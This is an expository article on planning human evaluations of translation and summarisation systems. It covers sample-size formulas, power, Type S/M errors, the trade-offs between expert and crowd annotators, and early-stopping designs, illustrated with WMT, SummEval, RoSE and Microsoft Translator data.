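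Most release decisions fall between these cases, because replacing a working system takes engineering time and may break something. The team can use a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that the new system is better, and set α to the risk it accepts of switching for no gain. The formula becomes n = 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)²/δ². With α = 0.5 the first z-value is zero, which gives the forced choice again. A team might accept a 20 per cent risk of switching to an equally good system and want a 90 per cent chance of adopting one that is a point better. The squared bracket is then (0.842 + 1.282)² = 4.51. For δ = 1, each count below is 2σ² times the bracket, with 2σ² = 742.7 for the noise-free annotator and 1,660 for real ones:

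| Goal | Squared bracket | Noise-free annotator | Real annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better system, 90% sign accuracy | 1.64 | 1,220 | 2,730 |
| Pick the better system, 95% sign accuracy | 2.71 | 2,010 | 4,490 |
| Adopt a better system with 90% probability, an equal one with 20% | 4.51 | 3,350 | 7,480 |
| Significant difference, power 0.80 | 7.85 | 5,830 | 13,000 |
| Significant difference, power 0.95 | 13.0 | 9,650 | 21,600 |

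The same saving is well known in early cancer trials, where patients are scarce. *Screened selection design for randomised phase II oncology trials* considers two treatments with response rates of 20 and 35 per cent. Even a lenient test for a difference, with α and β both at 0.2, requires 91 patients per treatment, or 63 if one-sided. For a 90 per cent chance of picking the better treatment, the forced-choice formula with each treatment's own variance gives (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) × 1.282² / 0.15² ≈ 28.3, which rounds up to 29 patients per treatment.

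Quality is rarely the only consideration. Dehbi and Hackshaw (2020), in *Sample size calculation in randomised phase II selection trials*, build a margin of practical equivalence into the sample size because doctors may prefer a slightly less effective treatment that is cheaper, less toxic or easier to give. A company might likewise release a translation system that scores half a point lower but costs much less to run.

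The number of judgements should also depend on how many people the choice affects. *Test & Roll* (2018) derives the most profitable size for an online experiment that ends in a choice between two versions of a product. That size is often well below what a significance test requires. It grows with the square root of the number of customers, so a choice for 100 times as many customers justifies a test ten times as large. The formula doesn't carry over directly to translation, where the main cost is annotators' pay rather than sales lost during the test. But it suggests that choosing a system for millions of users justifies more judgements than choosing an internal prototype.

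### Small studies that reach significance

On the WMT data, BERTScore matched a human evaluation with 600 real judgements per system. At that size, the standard error of the difference between two systems is 28.81 × √(2/600) = 1.663 points, so a true difference of one point is 1/1.663 = 0.601 standard errors. The better system scores higher in Φ(0.601) = 73 per cent of studies. That is modestly better than guessing, but it may be enough for an inexpensive and reversible decision.

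The same study is nearly useless as a significance test. An observed difference must exceed 1.96 × 1.663 = 3.26 points to be significant, so any significant result overstates the true one-point difference by a factor of at least 3.26. The better system comes out significantly ahead in Φ(0.601 − 1.960) = 8.7 per cent of studies and the worse one in Φ(−0.601 − 1.960) = 0.5 per cent, for a total power of 9.2 per cent.

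Gelman and Carlin have names for the two ways in which such results mislead. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction, and its rate here is 0.5/9.2, or about one significant result in 18. This is not the 27 per cent of all studies in which the worse system leads, because most of those are not significant. The Type M (magnitude) error, or exaggeration ratio, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true difference. Lu, Qiu and Deng, in *A note on Type S/M errors in hypothesis testing*, derived an exact expression for it. With φ for the height of the normal curve, the average significant difference is

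[0.601 × (0.0871 − 0.0052) + φ(1.359) + φ(2.561)] / 0.0923 = 2.41 standard errors

or 2.41 × 1.663 = 4.0 points, four times the truth.

Gelman and Carlin found that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 0.5, and sign errors when it falls below 0.1. At power 0.80, about one significant result in a million has the wrong sign. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for the others. The difference was significant, but earlier research on sex ratios made a true difference of even one percentage point implausible. If the true difference were 0.3 points, about 40 per cent of significant results from such a survey would have the wrong sign, and significant results would overstate the size of the difference 25-fold on average.

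The psychologist Daniel Lakens and several co-authors object to these measures in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*. They prefer to test whether a difference exceeds the smallest difference that matters. To warn against exaggeration, they suggest reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed difference that can be statistically significant. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, also calls the idea of a sign error conceptually incoherent. Gelman replied that he still recommends both measures for regular use, although he seldom needs them in his own work because he rarely selects results by significance.

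The critical effect size is more practical for small evaluations because it is 3.26 points whatever the true difference is, whereas the fourfold exaggeration depends on the assumption that δ is one point. Gelman rarely needs the measures because the exaggeration appears only when someone discards the non-significant results. Under that assumption, the observed differences average one point over all studies of this size. An evaluation campaign that publishes every comparison therefore avoids the exaggeration, even with 600 judgements per system.

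## Expert ratings of summaries, and what an expert's price buys

Wei and Jia had no professional judgements of the WMT translations, so they could not measure how much experts would have improved on the crowd. Summarisation allows a direct comparison, because Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had three experts and a pool of crowd workers rate the same machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. The dataset contains 1,700 summaries from 17 systems, according to *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023).

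Each summary got three ratings from experts and five from crowd workers. Annotators scored it from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences build on one another), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether the sentences are well formed) and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content). Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarisation, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and earned about $12 an hour.

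### Counts on a five-point scale

Wei and Jia averaged the four scores, so one judgement here is an average of four numbers. They then split its variance as they had for translation:

| | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Total standard deviation | 0.717 | 0.745 |
| Annotator noise | 0.293 | 0.475 |
| Segment quality | 0.655 | 0.574 |
| Noise share of variance | 17% | 41% |
| Real judgements per noise-free one | 1.20 | 1.69 |

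With α = 0.05 and power 0.95, a noise-free expert needs 2 × 0.655² × 13.0 / 0.1² ≈ 1,115 judgements per system to detect a true difference of 0.1 points. Real experts need 2 × 0.717² × 13.0 / 0.1² ≈ 1,337, and crowd workers 1,443. Larger differences are much cheaper:

| True difference δ | Noise-free expert | Real experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1,115 | 1,337 | 1,443 |
| 0.2 points | 279 | 334 | 361 |
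| 0.3 points | 124 | 149 | 160 |
| 0.5 points | 45 | 53 | 58 |

(Wei and Jia's caption again labels a standard deviation, 0.655, as a variance.)

A tenth of a point is 2.5 per cent of the range of a 1–5 scale. The same share of a 0–100 scale is 2.5 points, which would take the 2019 translation crowd 21,600/2.5² ≈ 3,460 judgements per system. Averaging four scores probably explains part of the difference, because some of their errors cancel out. A study that reports only coherence should therefore take its σ from coherence scores.

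BART, a pretrained neural model, has the highest average of the experts' published scores over the four qualities, at 4.57. LEAD-3, which just copies the first three sentences of the article, is about 0.01 points behind. The top five systems are within 0.07 points of one another, and detecting a true difference of that size would take 2 × 0.717² × 13.0 / 0.07² ≈ 2,730 judgements per system.

These counts are probably all somewhat too high. Wei and Jia describe the total as the variance of all the human judgements, which suggests that they pooled the 17 systems. A pooled variance includes the gaps between systems, but the formula requires the variance within one system. The 17 average scores have a variance of 0.158, largely because a few systems did badly. Subtracting that from the total leaves 0.514 − 0.158 = 0.356, which lowers the real experts' count for a 0.1-point difference from 1,337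 to 2 × 0.356 × 13.0 / 0.1² ≈ 926. Pooling matters less for translation. Even if the WMT systems' true scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, removing that variation would lower σ only from 28.81 to √(830.0 − 64) = 27.7.

### More texts or more opinions

For the 2019 translation crowd, scoring new segments was better value than collecting second opinions. To see how much the second and third expert ratings contribute here, write σ_q² for the segment-quality variance and σ_e² for the noise variance. All K judgements of one summary share its quality, so averaging them divides only the noise variance by K, and averaging over N texts then divides everything by N:

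Var(system score) = (σ_q² + σ_e²/K) / N

If the budget covers a fixed number of judgements, T = N × K, then N = T/K and the variance is (Kσ_q² + σ_e²)/T. The variance grows with K, so the best choice is K = 1, with each judgement on a different text.

When noise is small, judging the same summaries again lowers the minimum detectable difference much less than judging new texts. With 100 texts and one expert judgement each, the minimum detectable difference at power 0.95 is 3.605 × √(2 × 0.515/100) = 0.366 points. Adding two judgements of every summary triples the cost and lowers it only to 3.605 × √(2 × (0.429 + 0.0858/3)/100) = 0.345. Using the same 300 judgements on 300 different texts would lower it to 0.211. If the pooled variance is corrected for the gaps between systems, the three figures become 0.304, 0.279 and 0.176, so new texts are still the better use of the judgements.

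Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, tested the advice on real judgements. They had crowd workers judge the coherence and repetitiveness of summaries of 100 articles, with three annotators for every summary. From these data they drew smaller studies of equal cost, some with one judgement per summary and some with several, and compared their system scores with those of the full study. The scores from studies with one judgement per summary were always at least as close to the full study's scores, and mostly closer. In simulations, these studies also had more statistical power, especially when judgements were few.

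Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations in summarisation papers from 2017 to 2019. Only five reported using a single judgement per summary, and 51 used fewer than 35 articles. With 34 articles and three expert ratings of each summary, the minimum detectable difference is 3.605 × √(2 × 0.458/34) = 0.59 points. BART, from 2019, beat Pointer Generator, a well-known system from 2017, by 0.50 points, so a study of that size could easily have missed the difference between them.

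In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) used the SummEval data and reached a different conclusion. They simulated repeat evaluations by resampling the 100 articles, ranked the systems by relevance each time and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is roughly the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It levelled off at about 0.80 to 0.85, which means that two evaluations of this size disagree on 8 to 10 per cent of pairs. Adding articles seemed to help less and less, so they expected that making judgements more consistent would be more practical than collecting more of them.

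The variance split gives little support to that remedy. With three expert ratings per summary, noise accounts for 0.0286 of a variance of 0.458, so eliminating it would shrink the standard error by 3 per cent. Adding articles keeps reducing the standard error, though by less each time, because the error is proportional to 1/√N. Consistency might matter more for relevance alone, since the experts disagreed most on relevance and coherence. It also matters more in a paired analysis, because pairing does not reduce noise.

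### When a text costs more than a judgement

A second opinion can be worth buying if new texts are expensive. Suppose that each text costs t and each judgement costs r, so that a study costs N(t + Kr) per system. For a fixed budget, the best K minimises the product of variance and cost, in which N cancels:

(σ_q² + σ_e²/K)(t + Kr) = σ_q²t + σ_e²r + Kσ_q²r + σ_e²t/K

Only the last two terms depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

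K = (σ_e/σ_q) × √(t/r)

For the SummEval experts, σ_e/σ_q is 0.293/0.655 = 0.447, so three judgements per text would be ideal only if a text cost (3/0.447)² = 45 times as much as a judgement. Because K must be a whole number, it is more useful to know the cost ratio t/r above which two judgements per text beat one. This ratio is 2σ_q²/σ_e², which is 10 for the experts and 2.9 for the noisier crowd.

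The time an annotator spends reading the article belongs in r, because each new annotator has to read it. The price t covers only what a study pays once per text, such as a licence for a medical record or a fee for a professionally written reference summary. News articles cost almost nothing, so one judgement per summary is best for ranking news summarisers. Fabbri and colleagues wanted to test automatic metrics instead, and an accurate score for each summary is useful for that.

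### What precision alone is worth

The variance of a single judgement is 0.514 for experts and 0.555 for crowd workers, a ratio of 1.08. If both groups measured the same thing, 108 crowd judgements on separate texts would be as precise as 100 expert ones. Precision alone would then justify paying experts 8 per cent more per judgement, or $12.96 an hour instead of $12 if they worked at the same speed. Allowing for the pooled systems could raise this premium to at most 56 per cent (0.555/0.356 = 1.56), assuming that the crowd's scores did not distinguish the systems at all.

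The experts' scores were also less noisy partly because of a second round of rating. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. After the first round, alpha was 0.41 for the experts, below the crowd's 0.49. The experts then rechecked scores that differed by more than two points, while able to see one another's scores, and their alpha rose to 0.71.

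Alpha is roughly one minus the noise share of the variance, so the noise share fell from about 0.59 to 0.29. If the total spread stayed the same, the first-round noise variance was about 0.0858 × 0.59/0.29 = 0.175, not far below the crowd's 0.226. Ratings are also no longer independent once experts have adjusted them towards one another, so a mistake that the discussion led all three to make would be counted as segment quality.

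### Two groups, two rankings

The main reason to use experts is validity, meaning whether the scores measure what the study is meant to measure. Fabbri and colleagues averaged the experts' scores and the crowd workers' scores for each summary and found almost no correlation between the two. Wei and Jia found that the two groups also agreed little on the systems.

The crowd's scores for the four qualities were generally much alike, so the workers may have gone wrong by forming one overall impression of each summary and entering it four times. For example, one summary of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace was factually correct but repeated the word "camera" three times in a row. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd gave it 2.8 and 3.2. A well-written summary of the same story got 5.0 from the experts on all four qualities and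 between 3.4 and 3.8 from the crowd.

Collecting more crowd judgements cannot fix a disagreement between the crowd and experts. Suppose that, with unlimited judgements, experts would rate system A 0.3 points above system B and the crowd would rate it 0.1 points below. With 100 crowd judgements per system, A scores higher than B in Φ(−0.1/(0.745 × √(2/100))) = 17 per cent of studies. With 1,000 per system, that falls to 0.1 per cent.

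A budget shows how validity and price trade off. At the crowd's $12 an hour, a judgement that takes two minutes costs $0.40. Suppose an expert works at the same speed for four times the pay, or $1.60 per judgement. For two systems, $1,000 then buys 1,250 crowd judgements or 312 expert judgements per system, ignoring the cost of texts. The minimum detectable differences are

- crowd: 3.605 × 0.745 × √(2/1,250) = 0.107 points
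- experts: 3.605 × 0.717 × √(2/312) = 0.207 points

The crowd study's twofold advantage in sensitivity applies only to differences in crowd scores. Let λ be the fraction of a difference in expert scores between systems that also appears in the crowd's scores. The crowd study is the better buy only if λ is above 0.107/0.207 = 0.52. More generally, if experts cost R times as much per judgement, the threshold is √(1.08/R), which is 0.33 when R is 10. If the correlation between the groups is as low as in SummEval, λ may be well below both thresholds. A planner can estimate λ by having both groups judge a few systems that differ widely.

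This argument makes the questionable assumption that the experts' scores are the right standard. Three people who study summarisation may not want the same things from a summary as newspaper readers do. They also saw one another's scores before they agreed, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Their scores are most convincing on faults that anyone can check, such as repeated words or statements that the article contradicts. Relevance is harder to check because it depends more on what the reader wants to know.

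### Content units instead of ratings

Another way to get better judgements from a crowd is to ask an easier question. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) did this for the RoSE dataset in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. They broke each human-written reference summary into "atomic content units", short statements of a single fact. Crowd workers then decided whether a system's summary contained each fact. A summary's score is the share of units it contains.

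For a report on a football match between Chelsea and Arsenal, the units included "Oscar is Brazilian" and "Didier Drogba replaced Oscar". A summary by the BRIO system contained seven of the nine units, for a score of 0.78, and one by OpenAI's GPT-3 contained three, for 0.33. Since a long summary has more chances to include each fact, Liu and colleagues also computed a normalised score that penalises summaries longer than the reference. On the CNN/DailyMail news articles, which SummEval also used, the penalty multiplies the score of a summary 30 per cent longer than the reference by e^(−0.3/2) = 0.86.

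RoSE is much larger than SummEval. Its main test set has 500 CNN/DailyMail articles summarised by 12 systems. Two further test sets, one of very short news summaries and one of summarised chat conversations, have 500 texts and eight systems each. Three workers checked every summary in these three sets. Another 1,000 news articles were summarised by eight systems, with one worker checking each summary. Altogether, RoSE covers 22,000 summaries and about 50,000 judgements. Agreement between workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the SummEval crowd.

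With content units, the text price t is not negligible, because someone has to write the units for each reference summary. Liu and colleagues wrote them themselves, taking two to five minutes per reference summary and about 150 hours in total. They paid workers $0.15 to $0.55 to check one summary, at a rate of $12 an hour. At the midpoints, writing takes 3.5 minutes per article, or $0.70 at the same hourly rate, and each check costs $0.35. Comparing two systems on 500 articles with three workers per summary costs 500 × 2 × 3 × $0.35 = $1,050 for checking and 500 × $0.70 = $350 for writing. The same $1,400 would pay for 1,000 articles with one worker per summary, at $700 for checking and $700 for writing.

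The money is better spent on the larger set of articles. If noise makes up 1 − 0.76 = 0.24 of the variance of a single judgement, the variance of a system score is proportional to (0.76 + 0.24/3)/500 = 0.00168 in the first design and 1/1,000 = 0.00100 in the second. The minimum detectable difference is about 23 per cent smaller with one worker per summary. One worker per summary would still be the better choice even if the unit writers earned four times as much.

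### Estimating power by resampling

Liu and colleagues estimated power by bootstrapping rather than with the sample-size formula. For each pair of systems, they drew a bootstrap sample of n articles from those already annotated and tested whether the difference between the systems was significant at p < 0.05. They repeated this many times and took the share of significant results as the estimated power. This method doesn't assume normal scores or equal variances, and it accounts for the paired design because each article drawn includes both systems' scores.

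They grouped the pairs by their difference in ROUGE-1 recall, the percentage of words in the reference that also appear in the system's summary. For pairs that differed by one to two points, power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and 0.50 with 500. Typical evaluations at the time used 50 to 100 examples, enough to reach a power of 0.80 only for differences above five points. None of 39 summarisation papers from 2022 with a human evaluation had done a power analysis.

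Power is 0.50 when the true difference equals 1.96 standard errors, 0.80 when it equals 2.802, and 0.95 when it equals 3.605. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so these results imply that pairs one to two points apart need about 500 × (2.802/1.96)² ≈ 1,020 articles for power 0.80 and 500 × (3.605/1.96)² ≈ 1,690 for power 0.95.

Like observed power, resampling wrongly treats the observed difference as the true one. If two systems are equally good, chance still moves their observed difference away from zero, and each resample of the same size as the original sample adds a second chance error about as large. The two variances add, so the test statistic has a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1, and it passes ±1.96 in 17 per cent of resamples instead of 5. The estimated power for close pairs is therefore likely to be too high. A planner can avoid this by shifting one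 system's scores before resampling, so that the difference equals the smallest one that matters.

### Less noise or a different question

The higher agreement on content units could mean that workers make fewer errors, or that they are answering a different question. To find out, Liu and colleagues had the same pool of workers rate summaries of 100 of the articles from 1 to 5 in three other ways. The correlations below compare average scores for the 12 systems, using the normalised content-unit score:

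| What workers judged | Agreement (alpha) | Correlation with content units | Correlation with summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General impression, without the article | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Coverage of the article's key points | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.88 |
| Similarity to the reference summary | 0.27 | 0.76 | −0.55 |
| Content units | 0.76 | – | −0.30 |

Content units and the similarity rating both measure how much a summary has in common with the reference, and they rank the systems in much the same way. The main advantage of content units is that they reduce noise. Annotators agree far more when using them, and statistical power is far higher.

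The coverage rating correlates slightly negatively with content units and at 0.93 with the general impression of workers who had not seen the article, so it measures something other than content. Personal taste seems to play a large part. In a small study of four annotators, a worker's coverage scores correlated at 0.40 with the same worker's general impressions and at only 0.19 with other workers' coverage scores.

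The coverage and impression ratings had more power than content units, despite much lower agreement. Power depends on the size of the differences between systems as well as on noise, and workers consistently preferred systems that wrote longer summaries. A study can therefore have high power to detect a preference that has little to do with its stated question.

Content units are only as good as the reference summaries they come from. In SummEval, experts gave the reference summaries an average score of 4.07, lower than they gave 12 of the 17 systems. When Liu and colleagues' workers compared the references with four systems, they rated the references lowest for coverage and GPT-3 highest, but GPT-3 came last by content units. Its summaries may have contained important facts that the references left out.

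Given that weakness, an expert's time may be better spent listing the facts that a good summary must contain. The expert does this once per text, and crowd workers can then check summaries from any number of systems against the list. Comparing 12 systems on 500 articles with one expert rating per summary would cost 6,000 × $1.60 = $9,600. At the same $48 an hour, writing the lists would take about 29 hours and cost $1,400, and having one crowd worker check each summary would add 6,000 × $0.35 = $2,100.

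## 4,004 comparisons at Microsoft Translator: what a normal budget detects

When a company chooses between two good systems, they are usually closer in quality than many of the entries in a WMT contest. Wei and colleagues studied 4,004 such comparisons from two years of internal evaluation at Microsoft Translator. Each comparison had about 600 judgements per system on the 0–100 direct-assessment scale. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), which introduced the data, reports that paid bilingual annotators scored both systems on the same sentences, about 500 per campaign.

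These are the ten language pairs with the most comparisons:

| Translation from and to | Significant comparisons | Observed minimum detectable difference | Median observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 30 of 153 (20%) | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| English to German | 19 of 151 (13%) | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| French to English | 3 of 140 (2%) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| German to English | 27 of 130 (21%) | 1.9 | 0.6 |
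| Japanese to English | 78 of 127 (61%) | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| English to Japanese | 40 of 94 (43%) | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Italian to English | 2 of 81 (2%) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Chinese to English | 30 of 78 (38%) | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| English to Brazilian Portuguese | 28 of 74 (38%) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| English to Swedish | 31 of 73 (42%) | 4.4 | 1.4 |

(The paper labels the counts "Significant / insignificant", but the second number must be the total. The rows are in order of the number of comparisons, and only the second numbers fall steadily, from 153 to 73.)

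Of these 1,101 comparisons, 288 (26 per cent) reached significance. Wei and colleagues conclude that Microsoft spent most of its budget on declaring ties.

Only five of the 221 French–English and Italian–English comparisons were significant. Even if all the systems were equal, a test with α = 0.05 should find a difference in about 0.05 × 221 = 11 of them, so the test was probably too cautious. Wei and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one system's scores tend to rank higher. It treats the two sets of scores as independent, but they came from the same sentences, so part of the sampling error cancelled out when the systems were compared. *To Ship or Not to Ship* used a paired test and found 1,717 of 3,344 Microsoft comparisons (51 per cent) significant. The two papers used different selections of comparisons, so it isn't clear how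 much of the difference in detection rates is due to pairing.

### Why 3.8 points is too optimistic

To find the minimum detectable difference for a language pair, Wei and colleagues sorted its comparisons by observed difference and looked for the threshold above which at least 95 per cent were significant. For English to French the threshold was 3.8 points, and they took it to be the difference that the evaluation detects with power 0.95.

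They sorted the comparisons by observed difference, but power depends on the true difference. If every comparison had the same number of judgements and the same σ, and a t-test decided significance, the cut-off would be an observed difference of 1.96 standard errors, whatever the true differences were. Real cut-offs are blurrier, because σ and the sample size vary and the Mann–Whitney test uses ranks, but they should still be close to that value.

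A true difference equal to the cut-off of 1.96 standard errors gives a power of only 0.50. A power of 0.95 requires a true difference of 3.605 standard errors, which is 1.84 times the cut-off.

Wei and colleagues give standard deviations only for other datasets, so converting this to points requires borrowing one. The 2021 WMT crowd scores have a standard deviation of 29.4, which gives a standard error of 29.4 × √(2/600) = 1.70 points for a difference. The cut-off should then be about 1.96 × 1.70 = 3.3 points, which is within the range in the table. The difference detectable with power 0.95 is 3.605 × 1.70 = 6.1 points.

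Some of the cut-offs also rest on very few comparisons. French to English had only three significant results, so at most three comparisons can lie above a cut-off where 95 per cent are significant. For Italian to English the limit is two.

The median differences also contain noise. With a standard error of 1.70, two equal systems would show a median gap of 0.674 × 1.70 = 1.14 points, so the median of 1.2 for English to French is barely above what chance would produce. Five of the medians are between 0.5 and 0.7, below the gap that the borrowed figure implies for equal systems. The real sampling error in those languages must have been smaller, either because σ was lower or because both systems translated the same sentences.

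Wei and colleagues suggest the median as a target for anyone who wants half of the comparisons to reach significance, and they estimate that this needs at least twice as many judgements. Doubling looks far too small an increase for English to French. With independent samples and the borrowed σ, detecting a difference of 1.2 points with power 0.95 takes 2 × 29.4² × 13.0 / 1.2² ≈ 15,600 judgements per system, 26 times what Microsoft collected. Pairing would reduce that number, but probably not to the 1,200 that doubling would give.

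### Simulating lopsided scores

The estimate of twice as many judgements comes from the simulation in which Wei and colleagues modelled a score as 100 minus a draw from a gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ. This distribution has mean kθ and variance kθ², so if a system's scores have mean 100 − μ and variance σ², then k = μ²/σ² and θ = σ²/μ. For example, a system that averages 80 with a standard deviation of 25 has μ = 20, k = 0.64 and θ = 31.25.

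They fitted the model to the average mean and variance for each language pair, then searched for the sample size that gave power 0.95. These are the counts per system, half of the paper's totals:

| True difference | English to French | English to German | French to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6,249 | 4,452 | 3,747 | 4,686 |
| 1 point | 1,717 | 1,120 | 1,092 | 1,258 |
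| 2 points | 428 | 291 | 272 | 326 |
| 3 points | 202 | 143 | 135 | 155 |

For English to French, halving the difference from 2 points to 1 multiplies the count by 1,717/428 = 4.0, so the count again grows with the inverse square of the difference, not exponentially.

The simulated counts look much too low. For a one-point difference, the formula with the borrowed σ gives 2 × 29.4² × 13.0 / 1² ≈ 22,500 judgements per system, 13 times the simulated 1,717. Wei and Jia's figure for the 2019 crowd was 21,600.

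The choice of test may explain part of this. Suppose system A's scores are 100 minus a gamma variable with k = 1 and a mean of 20, so A averages 80 with a σ of 20. If system B averages 79 with the same σ, the gamma model gives its distribution a slightly different shape as well as a lower mean, and a rank test detects both differences. A random score of A's beats a random score of B's with probability 0.5218, so the Mann–Whitney test needs about 13.0 / (6 × 0.0218²) ≈ 4,600 judgements per system, compared with 10,400 for a t-test. Real scores may not follow the gamma model closely enough to give the rank test this advantage.

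Wei and colleagues call the simulated counts a lower bound and say that they match the observed cut-offs reasonably well, but the match is poor for English to French. According to the simulation, 600 judgements per system should be enough to detect a difference of √(1,717/600) = 1.7 points. The observed cut-off was 3.8 points, and if that is 1.96 standard errors, the detectable difference is 3.8 × 1.84 = 7.0 points. A planner would be safer using the formula with a σ taken from real scores.

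### Three planned looks at the data

A fixed design collects all its judgements before testing, even though a fraction of them would be enough when one system is far ahead. But testing as the scores come in and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false-alarm rate, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Three independent tests would give a rate of 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent. Successive tests share data, so the rate for three equally spaced tests is about 11 per cent, more than double the intended 5 per cent.

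Medical researchers have long used interim testing, which fixes the number of tests in advance and makes each one stricter. Wei and colleagues divided the budget into three equal batches and used the Pocock correction. After each batch, they tested all the scores collected so far and stopped if p was below 0.0221, a threshold that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. In a second version, they also abandoned a comparison as futile if p was above 0.5.

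A p-value of 0.0221 corresponds to 2.289 standard errors and one of 0.5 to 0.674. With 600 judgements per system and the borrowed σ of 29.4, the rules in points are:

| Judgements per system so far | Standard error | Declare a winner above | Give up below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.94 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 2.08 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 600 | 1.70 | 3.9 | – |

A fixed design would need only 3.3 points at the end, so the looks reduce power somewhat. Restoring that power requires a larger planned sample. In a software example in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the plan for a three-look Pocock design with power 0.90 is 1.151 times the fixed sample, which here means 600 × 1.151 ≈ 691 judgements per system. The study collects all of them only if neither of the first two looks ends it.

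Futility stopping saves the most judgements when two systems are nearly tied. If they are equal, about 52 per cent of studies stop at the first look and 20 per cent at the second. The average study then uses 0.52 × 200 + 0.20 × 400 + 0.28 × 600 ≈ 350 judgements per system instead of 600.

The rule can miss differences that might matter. If one system is truly 3 points better, the first look shows a gap of less than 2.0 points in either direction in 32 per cent of studies (Φ(−0.35) − Φ(−1.69)), and the researcher gives up. Giving up doesn't show that the systems are equal, because after 200 judgements each, even an observed difference of zero has a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±5.8 points (1.96 × 2.94).

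*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) offers another option for automatic benchmarks, which is to stop when the difference falls within a margin chosen in advance. Requiring the whole confidence interval to fit inside the margin supports a claim of equivalence, but it takes many more judgements than the p > 0.5 rule.

### What early stopping saved, and where it lost power

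Wei and colleagues tested the designs on the Microsoft data by drawing scores with replacement, 1,000 times for each pair of systems. Across both systems, interim testing needed 990 judgements to reach the average power that a fixed design reached with 1,200, a saving of about 18 per cent. At three times the budget, the saving rose to 27 per cent according to the abstract, or 28 per cent according to the results section. Wei and colleagues attribute these savings to "interim testing" in general, but the figures are probably for the version with futility stopping, since the plain version was only slightly better than a fixed design.

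Futility stopping ends many studies early, so a researcher can plan for 1,150 judgements per system and use about 600 on average. For the same average number of judgements, it raises power for pairs with moderate or large differences, which already had a fair chance of reaching significance, and lowers it for pairs with a low chance. A team that needs to detect half-point improvements, as in an ablation study, is therefore worse off with futility stopping.

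Like the RoSE power estimates, these results use each observed difference as the true one, although noise has made many nearly equal systems look further apart than they are. A real campaign would probably contain more near-ties, so its average power would be lower than in the simulation. The effect on the saving is hard to predict, because futility stopping also saves most on near-ties.

Medical research has found similar results. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) applied such designs to animal experiments that used 22.5 animals on average. Stopping only for a significant result reduced that average by slightly more than one animal. Pocock's design with futility stopping reduced it by nearly five, or about 22 per cent, but produced modestly fewer significant results.

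Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the difference between the systems. In the example above, researchers can declare a winner at the first look only if the observed difference is at least 6.7 points. If the true difference is 3 points, the observed one is at least 2.2 times too large (6.7/3). Anyone who wants to know how much better the winner is should keep collecting scores, or at least report that the study stopped early.

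### Adaptive designs since 2022

Wei and colleagues noted that their method handles only two systems at a time, whereas a contest like WMT ranks many. A protocol in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (2023) starts with every pair of systems undecided and buys further batches of human judgements only for pairs that remain so. (It also uses automatic scores to settle pairs sooner.)

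*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the budget fixed and assigns more of it to the leading systems. Every system is first judged on five texts. The next system to judge is then drawn at random, with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With 15 systems, the inverse ranks add up to 3.32, so the leader gets 1/3.32 = 30 per cent of the judgements and the last system gets 2 per cent. An equal split would give each system 6.7 per cent.

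Out of 1,500 judgements, the top two systems would get about 452 and 226, instead of the 100 each they would get from an equal split. If the ranks were right from the start, the standard error of the difference between them would fall by 42 per cent, from σ√(2/100) = 0.141σ to σ√(1/452 + 1/226) = 0.081σ. An equal split would need three times as many judgements to reach the same standard error.

Zouhar and colleagues simulated dynamic sampling on 37 WMT campaigns from 2023 to 2025. They measured agreement with the full ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect and mistakes near the top count most. Averaged over budgets, agreement was 0.951, compared with 0.924 for an equal split. WMT used the method live in 2026. It ranks the weaker systems less accurately than an equal split does, and it has no equivalent of Pocock's threshold to limit false alarms. Annotators may also become stricter as they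 see fewer bad translations, which a simulation on old scores cannot show.

Newer statistical methods let researchers check the results after every judgement. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them as a bet against the null hypothesis. The game is fair if the null is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to votes between two models' answers. Suppose a bettor starts with 1 unit and expects model A to win 60 per cent of votes. A vote for A multiplies the stake by 1.2, and a vote for B by 0.8. If A is no better than B, the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 1/0.05 = 20. The researcher can therefore declare A the winner as soon as the stake reaches 20, without deciding in advance when to check.

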